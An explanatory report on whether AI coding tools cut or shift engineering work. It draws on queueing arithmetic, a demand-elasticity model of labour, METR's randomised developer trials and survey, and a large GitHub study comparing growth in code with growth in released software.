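# Do AI coding tools reduce engineering work or shift it? Evidence on productivity, backlogs and hiring in software teams

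## How software work is queued, and where a productivity gain can go

AI coding tools are programs that write or change software on request. Some are coding assistants, which suggest code or answer questions while an engineer types. Others are coding agents, which carry out multi-step programming tasks, with or without a person watching. Adoption has been quick. Google Cloud's 2025 DORA survey of about 5,000 people found that 90% of developers used AI and that the median time spent working with it was two hours a day, according to *Knowledge Activation* (2026), a paper on supplying such tools with a firm's own know-how.

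Engineers who use AI coding tools often produce code faster, but that doesn't necessarily mean their employers need less engineering. *The Backlog Problem AI Didn't Solve* (Cross, 2026), an article for the software vendor Builder.io, describes product teams in which everyone works faster but "the backlog is the same size it was a year ago".

"Backlog paradox" here means that a team's productivity rises while its pending work and its need for engineers do not fall. Atlassian, which sells project-tracking software, describes a similar "AI efficiency paradox", in which individual speed gains are lost in handoffs, reviews and decisions before they reach customers. Hilton (2023), in *The infinite backlog problem*, had already described the backlog as a pit that development teams dig for themselves. Teams complained about long backlogs before coding agents became common, so a long backlog today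 is weak evidence about AI's effect either way.

### From request to release

Suppose a customer of an accounting program asks for a button that exports invoices to a spreadsheet. A product manager, who decides what the product should do next, adds the request to the backlog, the list of work the team has accepted or recorded but not finished. Teams typically break a backlog into units such as user stories, which are short descriptions of something a user wants to do. As Hilton notes, people from all over the organisation want things built. Because adding an item takes a minute and building it can take days, backlogs tend to hold many items that nobody will ever build. Their length is therefore a poor measure of how much work a firm would pay for.

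Some weeks later, an engineer picks up the export button and writes the code, saving her work as a series of commits, each a set of changes with a description. When the code seems to work, she submits a pull request, a proposed change that must be reviewed before it joins the shared code. Another engineer usually does the code review, reading the change, asking questions, and accepting it or sending it back. Meanwhile, a continuous integration (CI) system rebuilds the program and runs automated tests, as it does for every proposed change. The change may also need a security check and the product manager's sign-off. The customer can export an invoice only after the next release, the version that the company makes available to its users. If the button turns out to get dates wrong, the complaint enters the backlog as a new item.

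Throughput is the number of items a team finishes in a period, and lead time is the time from the request, or from the start of work, to delivery. People use "delivery velocity" loosely for either, so a claim about it means little without the specific measure. The bottleneck is the stage whose limited capacity sets the pace of the whole process.

Atlassian illustrates the problem with an invented engineer, Maya. By eleven in the morning, she has used an AI tool to finish a pull request that would once have taken her two days, and by evening she has finished the code for three features. Her reviewer has spent the morning in a planning meeting and already has a stack of changes to read, including two of hers from the day before. The product manager also has a queue. None of the three features ships that day, and by the end of the week the reviewer is skimming the changes. The story isn't evidence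 about real teams, and Atlassian sells tools for this kind of coordination, but the example shows how finished code can wait for both a reviewer and a product manager.

### Four outcomes of faster coding

A firm can use the gain to produce the same software with fewer engineers or fewer hours. The essay *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* cites research in which the effect on employment comes through slower hiring rather than more departures of any kind. Dismissing engineers means paying severance, hurts morale and loses the unwritten knowledge that makes the tools useful, while ordinary turnover shrinks a team within a few years anyway if leavers aren't replaced. A firm whose headcount has held steady for a year may therefore already need fewer engineers than it employs.

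Alternatively, the queue moves to a later stage. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly lists where work in progress piles up once coding takes little effort: product decisions, design reviews, quality checks, compliance, infrastructure and the release process. The essay *The final bottleneck* compares this with the British textile industry, where faster weaving made yarn the constraint. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different dates and found that code reviews became longer afterwards. In this case the firm still needs its engineers, but for different work.

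When code takes less time to write, more features become worth building. Suppose the export button would have taken five days and eleven customers wanted it, so it sat in the backlog for two years. Once it takes two days, somebody approves it. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) describes this as a rebound effect, in which the question shifts from whether software could do a job to whether using it is worthwhile. The paper treats the size of the effect, and whether it outweighs the labour saved, as an empirical question. The team finishes more, but its backlog stays long because newly worthwhile requests replace the finished ones. Some of the added work may still be poor value. The O'Reilly article points out that nobody had prioritised part of it because it did not matter much, and it now takes up review time and test capacity, which are still limited.

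Finally, there may have been no productivity gain. Engineers can feel faster without finishing sooner, and commit counts can rise because people save their work in smaller pieces. In that case, the backlog would be expected to stay the same.

A firm can show several of these outcomes in the same year, for example by leaving vacancies unfilled, letting its review queue grow and taking on small jobs it used to refuse. Three simple calculations help to distinguish them.

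### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, from computer design, describes how much a faster component can speed up a whole machine. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest doesn't change, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast.

Suppose the export button takes 100 hours of work, 30 of them coding. Doubling the speed of coding saves 15 hours, so the whole job takes 85 hours and is 1.18 times as fast. If coding took no time at all, the other 70 hours would remain, so a coding tool that doesn't reduce those hours can make the job at most 1.43 times as fast.

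Estimates of coding's share of working time vary widely around 30%, mostly because they define "coding" differently. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) puts writing and testing code at roughly 25 to 35% of the development life cycle. Developers spend 32% of their week writing or improving code according to the survey in Sonar's *How much time do developers spend actually writing code?*, compared with 16% in Atlassian's *Developer experience report 2025* (2025). In *Time Warp* (2025), 484 Microsoft developers reported spending about 11% of their week on coding, slightly less than on meetings and communication, with another 9% on debugging and 5% on pull requests and reviews. *Knowledge Activation* cites a JetBrains survey in which coding takes more than 60% of working time if it includes debugging and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does).

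| Share of work that is coding | Basis | Whole job if coding is twice as fast | Whole job if coding is instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | *Time Warp* | 1.06 times | 1.12 times |
| 16% | Atlassian | 1.09 times | 1.19 times |
| 30% | Example above | 1.18 times | 1.43 times |
| 32% | Sonar | 1.19 times | 1.47 times |
| 60% | JetBrains, in *Knowledge Activation* | 1.43 times | 2.50 times |

The ceiling depends heavily on the definition. An early assistant that completed lines of code sped up roughly the 11%, but an agent that also debugs and refactors works on a share closer to 60%, so its ceiling is higher.

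The law assumes that the rest of the work stays the same, but it may not. If faster coding produces changes that are longer or harder to check, the rest will take more than 70 hours. An extra 15 hours, about a fifth more, would cancel the benefit of doubling coding speed. AI that reviews or tests code tends to reduce the time spent on the rest of the work.

The formula gives the effort that one feature takes. Using it to predict throughput also assumes that saved hours can go wherever the team needs them. An engineer who does every stage herself can put her 15 saved hours into the next feature and finish 1.18 times as many. Where some people write code and others review it, the writers' spare hours don't help a reviewer who is already full, and the team may finish no more than before. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* makes this point with the theory of constraints, the management writer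 Eliyahu Goldratt's principle that speeding up a step other than the bottleneck does not raise a system's output. The principle also explains a mismatch in Atlassian's account, where the arithmetic allows a 1.11-fold improvement when individual work is 20% of the total and doubles in speed, but Maya's team finishes no more than it did the quarter before.

### Little's law

Much of a feature's lead time is waiting rather than work. Average waits follow Little's law, which the operations researcher John Little proved in 1961. Little (2011), in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*, writes it as L = λW, where L is the average number of items in a system, λ is the average rate at which they arrive, and W is the average time each one spends there. Little explains the law by noting that an item in a queue is also waiting, so every day it stays adds both to the number present and to the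 total waiting time.

In a steady state, items leave as fast as they arrive, and the law becomes

average wait = items in the queue / items finished per week.

In *Little's Law*, Little and Graves (2008) apply the law to a student's e-mail. She receives 50 messages a day that need an answer and has 150 unanswered on average. Dividing 150 by 50 gives her average reply time, three days, without timing individual messages.

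A software team with 200 items in its backlog that finishes 20 a week has an average wait of ten weeks. If better tools let the team finish 30 a week but the backlog grows to 300, people who file requests still wait ten weeks on average, even though output has risen by half.

If the backlog stays at 200 while the team finishes 30 items a week, the average wait drops to 6.7 weeks. A productivity gain can therefore speed up delivery to customers without shortening the backlog. A steady backlog with higher throughput also means that demand has grown, because about 30 new items must now arrive each week to keep the list at 200, up from 20 before.

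Little and Graves stress that the law holds regardless of how many people do the work, the order in which they take items, or how much the items vary. It does assume a steady state, which real backlogs often lack. If 35 items arrive each week and the team finishes 30, the list grows by 260 in a year, and dividing its length by the weekly output gives a waiting time that soon goes out of date. Little shows that the formula also holds exactly over any finite period, but only for the waiting that falls inside that period, which is a serious omission when a list is full of two-year-old requests. Item counts are also an unreliable measure of work, because thirty small items a week may amount to less work than twenty large ones, and deleting a hundred stale requests shortens the queue without anyone building anything.

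Little's law connects the averages but does not predict how long a queue will become. That takes a fuller model, such as the one Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) built for AI-assisted work in *Queue & AI*. Tasks arrive at random and draw on a fixed supply of human attention. A person either does a task by hand or reviews an AI draft, which takes almost no human time to produce. Some errors in the drafts get through review and come back later as rework. Waits depend heavily on utilisation (ρ), the share of the available attention that tasks use. The average wait is proportional to ρ/(1 − ρ), which is 1 at 50% utilisation, 4 at 80% and 9 at 90%. At 100%, waits grow without limit.

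Waits also lengthen when tasks vary more in size. In one worked example, a manual task takes an hour on average, with little variation. With AI, every task takes half an hour of review and 15% also need a long repair, which brings the average to 0.85 hours per task. Although the AI route is faster on average, it produces longer queues when the team is not very busy, because an occasional big repair holds up everything behind it. With one task arriving every two hours, the formula gives an average wait of 0.55 hours by hand and 0.71 with AI. With nine tasks arriving every ten hours, the AI route has the shorter wait, at 3.11 hours compared with 4.95 by hand. The two waits are equal at about 0.76 tasks an hour.

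These parameters are illustrative and do not come from any real team. The comparison also holds the number of arriving tasks fixed, and faster drafting may well bring in more. With the same figures, the average wait would rise from 2.2 hours to 5.4 if a team went from handling 0.8 tasks an hour by hand to taking on 1.0 an hour with AI. Bartolucci and Vivo also deduce that as the queue grows, each minute of careful checking delays more people, so it is rational for a reviewer to check fewer drafts, as Maya's skimming colleague does.

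### How much labour the work needs

The effect on jobs depends on how much more software people want when it gets cheaper. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand (e), the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. Bessen (2019) makes this argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, using cloth as the example.

Output equals productivity times labour. In a competitive market the price equals the wage divided by productivity, so multiplying productivity by g divides the price by g. If the price elasticity of demand, e, is constant, buyers want g^e times as much. Each unit takes 1/g as much labour, so the labour needed is multiplied by g^e / g, or g^(e−1).

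Take g = 1.5, a productivity gain of half.

- At e = 0.5, demand rises 1.22 times and labour falls to 0.82 of its former level.
- At e = 1, the two effects cancel and labour stays at 1.
- At e = 1.5, demand rises 1.84 times and labour grows to 1.22 times its former level.

The same tool can therefore shrink or enlarge a profession, depending on how strongly demand responds to price (its elasticity), which is not a property of the tool. In Bessen's full model, elasticity changes as prices fall. People will buy a first set of clothes at almost any price, but cloth curtains only when cloth is cheap. While most possible uses are still too expensive, a price cut raises demand a lot; once people have met most of their needs, further cuts add little. There is disagreement about where software stands on that path and whether the Jevons paradox, in which more efficient use of a resource raises its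 total use, is relevant. Bessen (2026), in *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*, reports record developer employment after three years of AI use, which fits an elasticity above one but would also fit growth from other causes.

The formula assumes that wages stay fixed, that labour is the only cost, and that the whole productivity gain reaches the buyer as a lower price. The last assumption is doubtful for software. Companies such as banks and retailers build much of it for internal use, so it never has a price, and a vendor with few rivals can keep the saving as profit. If productivity rises 1.5 times but the price falls only by a factor of 1.2, even at e = 1.5 the labour needed drops to 0.88 times its original level.

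The relevant g is also the gain for the whole process. If coding is 30% of the work, doubling its speed gives a g of 1.18. Labour then falls to 0.92 at e = 0.5 and rises to 1.08 at e = 1.5. On these assumptions, even a large improvement in coding changes the need for engineers by only about 8% in either direction.

Bessen's formula also assumes that technology makes workers more productive without taking over their jobs. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) drops that assumption in a simulated labour market where AI can fill vacancies itself. At an elasticity of 1.5, where Bessen's formula predicts employment growth, unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points, and reduced hiring accounts for more of the lost jobs than layoffs do. Displacement nearly vanishes only at elasticities of 4 and 8. An elasticity slightly above one therefore offers less protection if AI can do the whole job, but the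 simulation cannot establish the break-even point for real engineers because its elasticities are inputs.

### Separating the tool's effect from everything else

A firm that adopts a coding tool and then ships more software might have shipped more anyway. Difference-in-differences accounts for this by comparing the change among adopters with the change among firms that had not yet adopted. Suppose adopters go from 100 pull requests a month to 130 while the other firms go from 100 to 110. The estimated effect is 20 pull requests a month, because 10 of the extra 30 would probably have come anyway. The method assumes that output in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool. This assumption fails if, for instance, firms adopt just as they begin a big project. Chen and Stratton use a staggered version, in which firms adopt at different dates and later adopters serve as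 a comparison for earlier ones.

Any such estimate comes with a confidence interval, a range that allows for chance in who and what the researchers observed. If they repeated a study many times, about 95% of its 95% intervals would contain the true value. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, found in early 2025 that developers took 19% longer with AI tools, with an interval from 2% to 39% longer. Zero lies outside that range, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. In its data from later that year, which the O'Reilly article also reports, returning developers took 18% less time, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. That range includes zero, so the later data are consistent with a large gain, no effect or a modest slowdown.

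## METR's experiments: are experienced developers faster with AI?

In a randomised trial, chance decides when people use the tool, so researchers don't have to assume that earlier and later adopters would otherwise have changed in the same way. METR ran its first such trial from February to June 2025. The AI tools it tested are now far out of date, so its result is of historical interest, but the trial is still unusual because it measured both how fast developers worked and how fast they thought they worked.

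### The 2025 trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, studied 16 open-source developers. On average, the developers had worked on their projects for five years and made 1,500 commits. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

Each developer listed real bug fixes, features and other tasks the project needed, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed for each task. When AI was allowed, the developer could use any tool, or none. Most chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers usually recorded their screens, and they reported their own working time, including time spent on changes a reviewer asked for.

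Earlier field experiments counted commits, pull requests or lines of code, all of which can rise without more work getting done. METR's developers defined their tasks before each one was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI, so AI couldn't inflate the number of tasks.

The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 of them with AI allowed. After adjusting for difficulty, the tasks with AI allowed took 19% longer than the rest. The raw difference was 34%, but those tasks happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts.

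The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, they expected to take 76 minutes with it, believed afterwards that they had taken 80, and actually took 119. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% saving and machine-learning specialists 38%. The developers misjudged AI's effect even though they were decent judges of a task's size. Their forecasts correlated with actual times at about 0.6, where 1 would be a perfect match.

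For a team of such developers, an unchanged backlog would be no paradox.

### Why AI slowed them down

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers already knew the code well, and they lost more time on the tasks they knew best. The projects were big and complicated, and the AI lacked the unwritten knowledge that contributors pick up over years. The AI was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to the code they accepted. Screen recordings showed that they spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and another 4% waiting for it.

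The fifth cause was over-optimism. Since AI was optional, a developer who noticed that it was costing her time could have stopped using it.

With 16 developers, the trial was too small to test these causes separately, and the paper treats them as suggestive. But it finds evidence against some other explanations, such as outdated models, cheating, or the choice of statistical method.

The effect of inexperience with AI tools is harder to judge. In a July 2026 note, METR researcher Thomas Kwa attributes part of the developers' misperception to it (Kwa, 2026). Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but those who had were slowed by a similar amount, and performance did not clearly improve over the first 30 to 50 hours of use.

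Kwa estimates that the ten developers whose data allow the comparison also added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines of code per pull request when they could use AI. Some of the extra lines may be useful tests or documentation, but a reviewer still has to read them all, so a developer's own hours can understate how much time a change takes the team.

Becker and colleagues note that the slowdown they measured does not rule out large gains from AI coding tools on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

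### The repeat, and the people who wouldn't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex were spreading among open-source developers. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) reports on 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, who worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories.

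Returning developers took 18% less time with AI. New recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Some recruits worked on smaller and younger projects, where the first paper suggests gains should be larger, so their weaker result is a little surprising. But their interval falls within the much wider one for returning developers, so the difference may be due to chance.

METR considers the data an unreliable guide to AI's current effect, mainly because some developers and tasks are missing from it. More developers than before refused to do half their work without AI. They were probably the ones who would gain most from using AI, so their absence makes the measured speed-up too small.

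Among the developers who did take part, 30% to 50% told METR they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Holding back these tasks also makes the speed-up look too small, and the error can be large. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI saves 5% of the time on seven and 50% on the other three. Her true saving is 18.5%, but the trial would record only 5% if she held back those three.

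METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made both problems worse because developers may be less willing to work without AI for lower pay.

Some participants didn't finish tasks once they learned that they couldn't use AI on them, and one finished none of those tasks. If the unfinished tasks were the slow ones, work without AI looks faster than it really is, which again understates AI's benefit.

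Time logging could bias the result in either direction. A developer may start an agent on one task and work on something else until it finishes. Logging the whole period would make AI look slower than it was, while logging only the time spent giving instructions, and not the time lost switching between tasks, would make it look faster. Some developers also said that the quality of the finished work differed with and without AI, which a comparison of times wouldn't capture.

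METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound, and that developers were likely faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before. This assumes that people who expect to gain more really do, which the first trial gives some reason to doubt. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a re-analysis by the blogger TFD (2026), modestly supports this assumption. The time saving was 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour, and 5% on the rest.

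TFD estimates an average speed-up of 6% across the whole sample. The figure rises to about 20% if half the tasks and developers are missing and their gains would have been similar to the largest in the data. TFD deliberately uses assumptions that favour a large speed-up, but the adjustment could still be too small. Cutting a task from 20 hours to two saves 90% of the time, far more than the 25% estimated for the fastest-improving developer in the data.

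In the trial, AI is unlikely to have saved the new recruits much more than 15% of their time, on average, on the tasks they submitted. If it was saving them far more than that in late 2025, the savings came from work they did not submit to METR.

### What technical workers report

METR surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April 2026 and published the results in May as *Measuring the Self-Reported Impact of Early-2026 AI on Technical Worker Productivity*. Only 87 of them were software engineers. The largest group was academics and PhD students, with 129 people.

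The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked about value, meaning what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable". For example, it asked how many months it would have taken to deliver equally valuable work without AI. Across three such questions, the median reported gain in value was between 1.4 and 2 times.

METR gives several reasons to doubt that the gains are this large. It used a convenience sample, and only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, so those with strong views about AI may be over-represented. Two of the value questions should have produced roughly matching answers but didn't. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other subgroup. They may have learned caution from the 2025 trial, but they may also be over-correcting or doing different work.

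The researchers then examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. In the two cases where they could inspect public work, they were confident the respondents were overstating their gains. Two other accounts didn't fit what the researchers knew of the agents' abilities. One person seemed to have agents producing an impressive amount of work, though the gain looked more like speed or quantity than value. The last two had given too little information to judge.

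Respondents also estimated that AI had already multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025. The developers in the first trial had forecast a 24% time saving, equivalent to working 1.32 times as fast. The survey answers therefore match what developers believed at the time, but the trial measured a slowdown.

The trial's developers thought AI made them 1.25 times as fast, but they were actually 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If the survey respondents overestimated by the same factor, their threefold speed-up would really be roughly twofold, and the value of their work would change by a factor of between 0.94 and 1.34. Nobody knows whether the error is still that large, and the survey respondents had better tools and more practice with them.

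### Task substitution

Developers could accurately report a larger gain in speed than in value, because people change what they work on when some tasks take less time. Suppose an engineer used to finish ten tasks a month, each worth 10 to her company. With AI, she finishes those ten and twenty more that are the same size but worth only 3 each. She now completes three times as many tasks, but their total value is only 1.6 times as high, at 160 instead of 100. She can truthfully say that the month's work would have taken three months without AI.

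The twenty small tasks are the kind that sit near the bottom of a backlog or never get written down. In *Task Substitution and Uplift*, METR (2026) calls a task a "Cadillac task" when someone does it only because AI has made it quick, and it adds much less value than the time saved suggests. Kwa mentions a tool that displays how a project's tasks depend on one another, which colleagues built but wouldn't have written by hand.

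A few such tasks can produce a large speed-up figure. METR gives the example of someone who spends a tenth of the week building a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. Even if AI doesn't speed up the rest of the week's work, the overall speed-up is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30, or 3.9 times.

There are therefore three ways to measure the gain. The first is how much faster a person could now do the tasks she did before AI. The second is how much longer the tasks she does now would have taken before AI. The third is how much the value of what she produces has changed. METR illustrates them with an engineer who splits an eight-hour day equally between documents and pull requests, and for whom AI speeds up only the pull requests. Value is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests, so code without any documents is worth nothing.

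| Measure of the gain | Pull requests twice as fast | Pull requests five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved on the old tasks | 1.33 times | 1.67 times |
| Value produced | 1.41 times | 2.24 times |
| Time saved on the new tasks | 1.50 times | 3.00 times |

In the right-hand column, a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. The engineer used to finish four documents and 0.8 of a pull request a day, and now finishes four of each. Her current daily output would have taken 24 hours without AI, so she is three times as fast, but she produces only 2.24 times the value. This is close to the pattern in the survey.

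The order of the three measures holds generally if people divide their time to get the most value and know how much AI helps with each task. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) sets out the underlying model, which treats hours as prices and the working day as the budget. The developers in the 2025 trial didn't know how much AI was helping, and people who misjudge this can divide their time badly, which can reverse the order.

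The value measure is the most useful of the three for a firm deciding how many engineers it needs. A manager who hears "three times as fast" and cuts the team to a third would lose valuable work, because each remaining engineer produces less than three times as much value as before.

### METR's work since June 2026

Anthropic has reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa uses this figure to estimate how much more a researcher there gets done. He assumes that coding took half the working time before AI, that AI doesn't help with the other half, and that output is the square root of the product of code and other work. Eight times the code then gives √8, or about 2.83, times the output.

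If every piece of research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, then by Amdahl's law, speeding up the coding half could at most double both research output and the amount of code. The amount of code has grown eightfold, so Kwa infers that researchers can partly replace other work with more code.

The inference fails if the extra lines are padding. If AI code is 1.83 times as long, which was the first trial's central estimate, the eightfold rise shrinks to 4.4-fold and the gain in output falls to about twofold. Kwa's best guess is 2.5 times. Other METR researchers disagree with his assumptions, and the calculation has no comparison group.

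METR researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how they analysed the benchmarks (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). They tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate also concerns the progress of models and cannot be straightforwardly converted into hours saved on a developer's task.

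METR has since tried an experiment that doesn't require anyone to give up AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot METR published on 30 November, randomly assigned participants to work with either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same program run faster, a script for adapting an AI model to a particular job. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because METR chose the task, participants couldn't hold back the work that AI does best. But the speed-up compares two AI models on a single task, and the pilot had no group working without AI.

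## 100,000 GitHub developers: much more code, modestly more released software

METR timed developers on individual tasks, which doesn't show how much of their extra code reaches users. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracks output from the lines a developer writes to the versions their projects release. It covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, review each other's changes and publish releases.

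Anyone can read a public GitHub project's history, including its commits, pull requests and releases, but it often doesn't show whether the author used AI. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, provided some of this missing information through confidential records of who subscribed to its coding tool, GitHub Copilot, and which features they used. The combined data run from 2022 to March 2026. Microsoft sells Copilot, and the National Bureau of Economic Research, which circulates the paper by Demirer and colleagues, notes that at least one author has disclosed other relevant relationships.

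### Three generations of tools

The sample for autocomplete, an early kind of coding assistant, is about 14,000 people who subscribed to Copilot in the second half of 2022, when autocomplete was its only AI feature.

Interactive agents, which spread from early 2025, edit files and run tests while the developer watches. One of them, Claude Code, reads its instructions from a file with a distinctive name, so the researchers dated a developer's adoption of the tool from when she first committed such a file.

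Autonomous agents take a task, work on it alone on a remote computer and return a pull request. The study covers OpenAI's Codex and Copilot's autonomous agent, both of which leave identifiable marks on the pull requests they open. People who adopt an autonomous agent usually use interactive ones too. The researchers therefore attribute the commits in agent-made pull requests to autonomous agents, and any increase in these developers' other work to interactive agents.

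### A match from one year earlier

Demirer and colleagues paired each adopter with a developer who had never adopted any of the tools. Someone who started using Codex on 1 July 2025 might be paired with someone who opened a pull request on 1 July 2024. From the candidates, they chose the one whose commit count over the previous eleven weeks was closest to the adopter's.

The study compares adopters with developers from a year earlier because many developers in 2025 used AI without leaving any public trace. Including these hidden users in the comparison group would make the tools look less effective. Non-adopters in 2025 may also have been less active programmers in general.

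The researchers then used difference-in-differences, measuring each person's output relative to its earlier level. Suppose an adopter goes from 5 commits a week to 11, while her match goes from 5 to 5.5. Her output is 2.2 times its old level and her match's is 1.1 times, so the estimated effect is the difference, or 110% of her earlier output. The main results use weeks 21 to 30 after adoption because people try out a new tool intensively at first, and commits rose by 259% in the first week with an agent.

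The headline figures average these percentages across developers, so an occasional programmer counts as much as a prolific one. If one person goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but their combined commits rise by only 11%.

### From lines of code to releases

The table shows the cumulative effects as developers adopt each new generation of tools. "Projects" is the number of separate repositories a developer contributes to in a week.

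| Weekly output per developer | Autocomplete | Plus interactive agents | Plus autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +970% | +1,628% |
| Files changed | +51% | +238% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +145% | +179% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +76% | +148% |
| Projects | +14% | +39% | +53% |
| Releases | +10% | +30% | +30% |

Demirer and colleagues round the commit figures to 40%, 140% and 180%, and the final project and release figures to 50% and 30%. Interactive agents on their own raised lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%.

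The totals are sums of separate estimates from the three columns, and no developer in the study was measured for all three. Autocomplete was measured on people who adopted it in 2022, and agents on people who adopted them in 2025. If the gains compound rather than add, commits rise by 230% and releases by 33%, which widens the gap between them.

The last column shows no increase in releases because the researchers assumed none, as they had no way to separate an autonomous agent's contribution to a release from its user's. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, an article for the MIT Sloan School of Management, gives a simpler reason, that these agents cannot release software themselves. Any help that autonomous agents gave with releases is probably already in the 20% estimate for interactive agents, which includes people who used both.

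The gap between autocomplete and agents is partly due to differences in who used them. Autocomplete subscribers had been making about 18 commits a week, compared with about 6 for agent adopters, and busy developers tend to gain less in percentage terms. But agents still had a larger effect in the most active quarter of each sample, raising commits by 62%, compared with 21% for autocomplete.

Results also differ by tool. Claude Code users made 199% more commits and 29% more releases. Codex users made 94% more commits outside the agent's own pull requests, but their releases rose by only 0.2%, with a 95% interval from about 8% fewer to 9% more. The tools may differ in quality, or they may attract different developers. Among the earliest Claude Code users, the effect on commits jumped after Anthropic released a stronger model, Opus 4.5, in November 2025, so better models probably explain some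 of the growth over time. The data don't cover models released since March 2026.

Wordier code may account for some of the extra lines, but the rise in pull requests is harder to explain this way. Developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller commits, since lines per commit did not fall. The averages imply roughly five times as many lines per pull request with interactive agents.

A 20% increase in releases would be a real gain, so LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, went too far in concluding that AI makes developers "busier, not more productive". But the implied effect on jobs is much smaller than if output had doubled, as commits did. A manager who put the commit figure of 2.09 times into Bessen's formula would expect the need for labour to fall by 31% at a price elasticity of 0.5, or rise by 45% at an elasticity of 1.5. Using the release figure, the manager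 would expect a change of only about 9% either way.

### The weak-link model

Economists use "weak link" to mean a bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues apply the idea to a chain of six stages, in which lines of code make up files, files make up commits, and so on through pull requests and projects to releases.

Each stage after the first combines two inputs, the output of the previous stage (x) and the effort that goes into the current one (e). For a pull request, x is the commits and e is the work of putting them together and checking them. The stage's output is

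y = [αx^ρ + (1 − α)e^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

α sets the weight on the previous stage's output, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, plenty of code can make up for a shortage of reviewers. As σ approaches zero, the inputs must be used in fixed proportions, like car bodies and wheels.

AI can either make each hour of a person's work more productive or produce work that a person then reviews. In the second case, only reviewed work counts. If a developer can review four pull requests an hour and has two hours to spare, an agent that produces ten pull requests has added eight.

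To see how a gain travels along the chain, suppose that the previous stage's output is multiplied by A while effort at the current stage stays the same. The current stage's output is then multiplied by

G = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ),

where θ is the percentage by which output rises when the previous stage's output rises by one percent. G then takes the place of A at the next stage.

An illustrative example uses equal weights, so θ is 0.5, and the paper's estimate of 0.25 for σ, which makes ρ equal to −3.

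- Doubling the previous stage's output gives (0.5 × 0.125 + 0.5)^(−1/3), or 1.21, a gain of 21%.
- Multiplying it by ten gives (0.5 × 0.001 + 0.5)^(−1/3), a gain of about 26%.
- With unlimited output from the previous stage, the first term disappears and the gain is 0.5^(−1/3), which is also about 26%.

Doubling the previous stage's output therefore brings most of the possible benefit. After that, only more or better effort at the current stage makes much difference.

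The researchers estimated σ and θ from autocomplete alone, because it helps only with writing code. Starting from its 228% increase in lines of code, they found that a σ of 0.25 and a θ of 0.75 best reproduced the increases at the five later stages. With those values, the formula gives 30% more commits and 9% more releases, compared with measured increases of 36% and 10%. Even unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9%, because the gain passes through five later stages where human effort is unchanged.

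Interactive agents did better, with 20% more releases. Demirer and colleagues infer that agents also help at later stages, for example by summarising a change for its reviewer. If future tools do more of this, more of the gain could reach users.

The two fitted numbers are only indirect evidence of a review bottleneck, because the researchers, unlike Chen and Stratton, did not observe how long reviews took. The model also holds human effort fixed, whereas a real team can move the hours it saves on coding to reviewing or testing.

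A computer scientist's blog post, also titled *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), objects that software development isn't a production line, since a single commit can change fifty files. The post then applies Amdahl's law to the gains in commits and releases to estimate what share of the process AI speeds up. The estimate is about 35% for all three generations of tools, which would cap the increase in releases at 53%. The agreement between the three estimates is limited evidence, because the one for autonomous agents assumes that they add nothing to releases.

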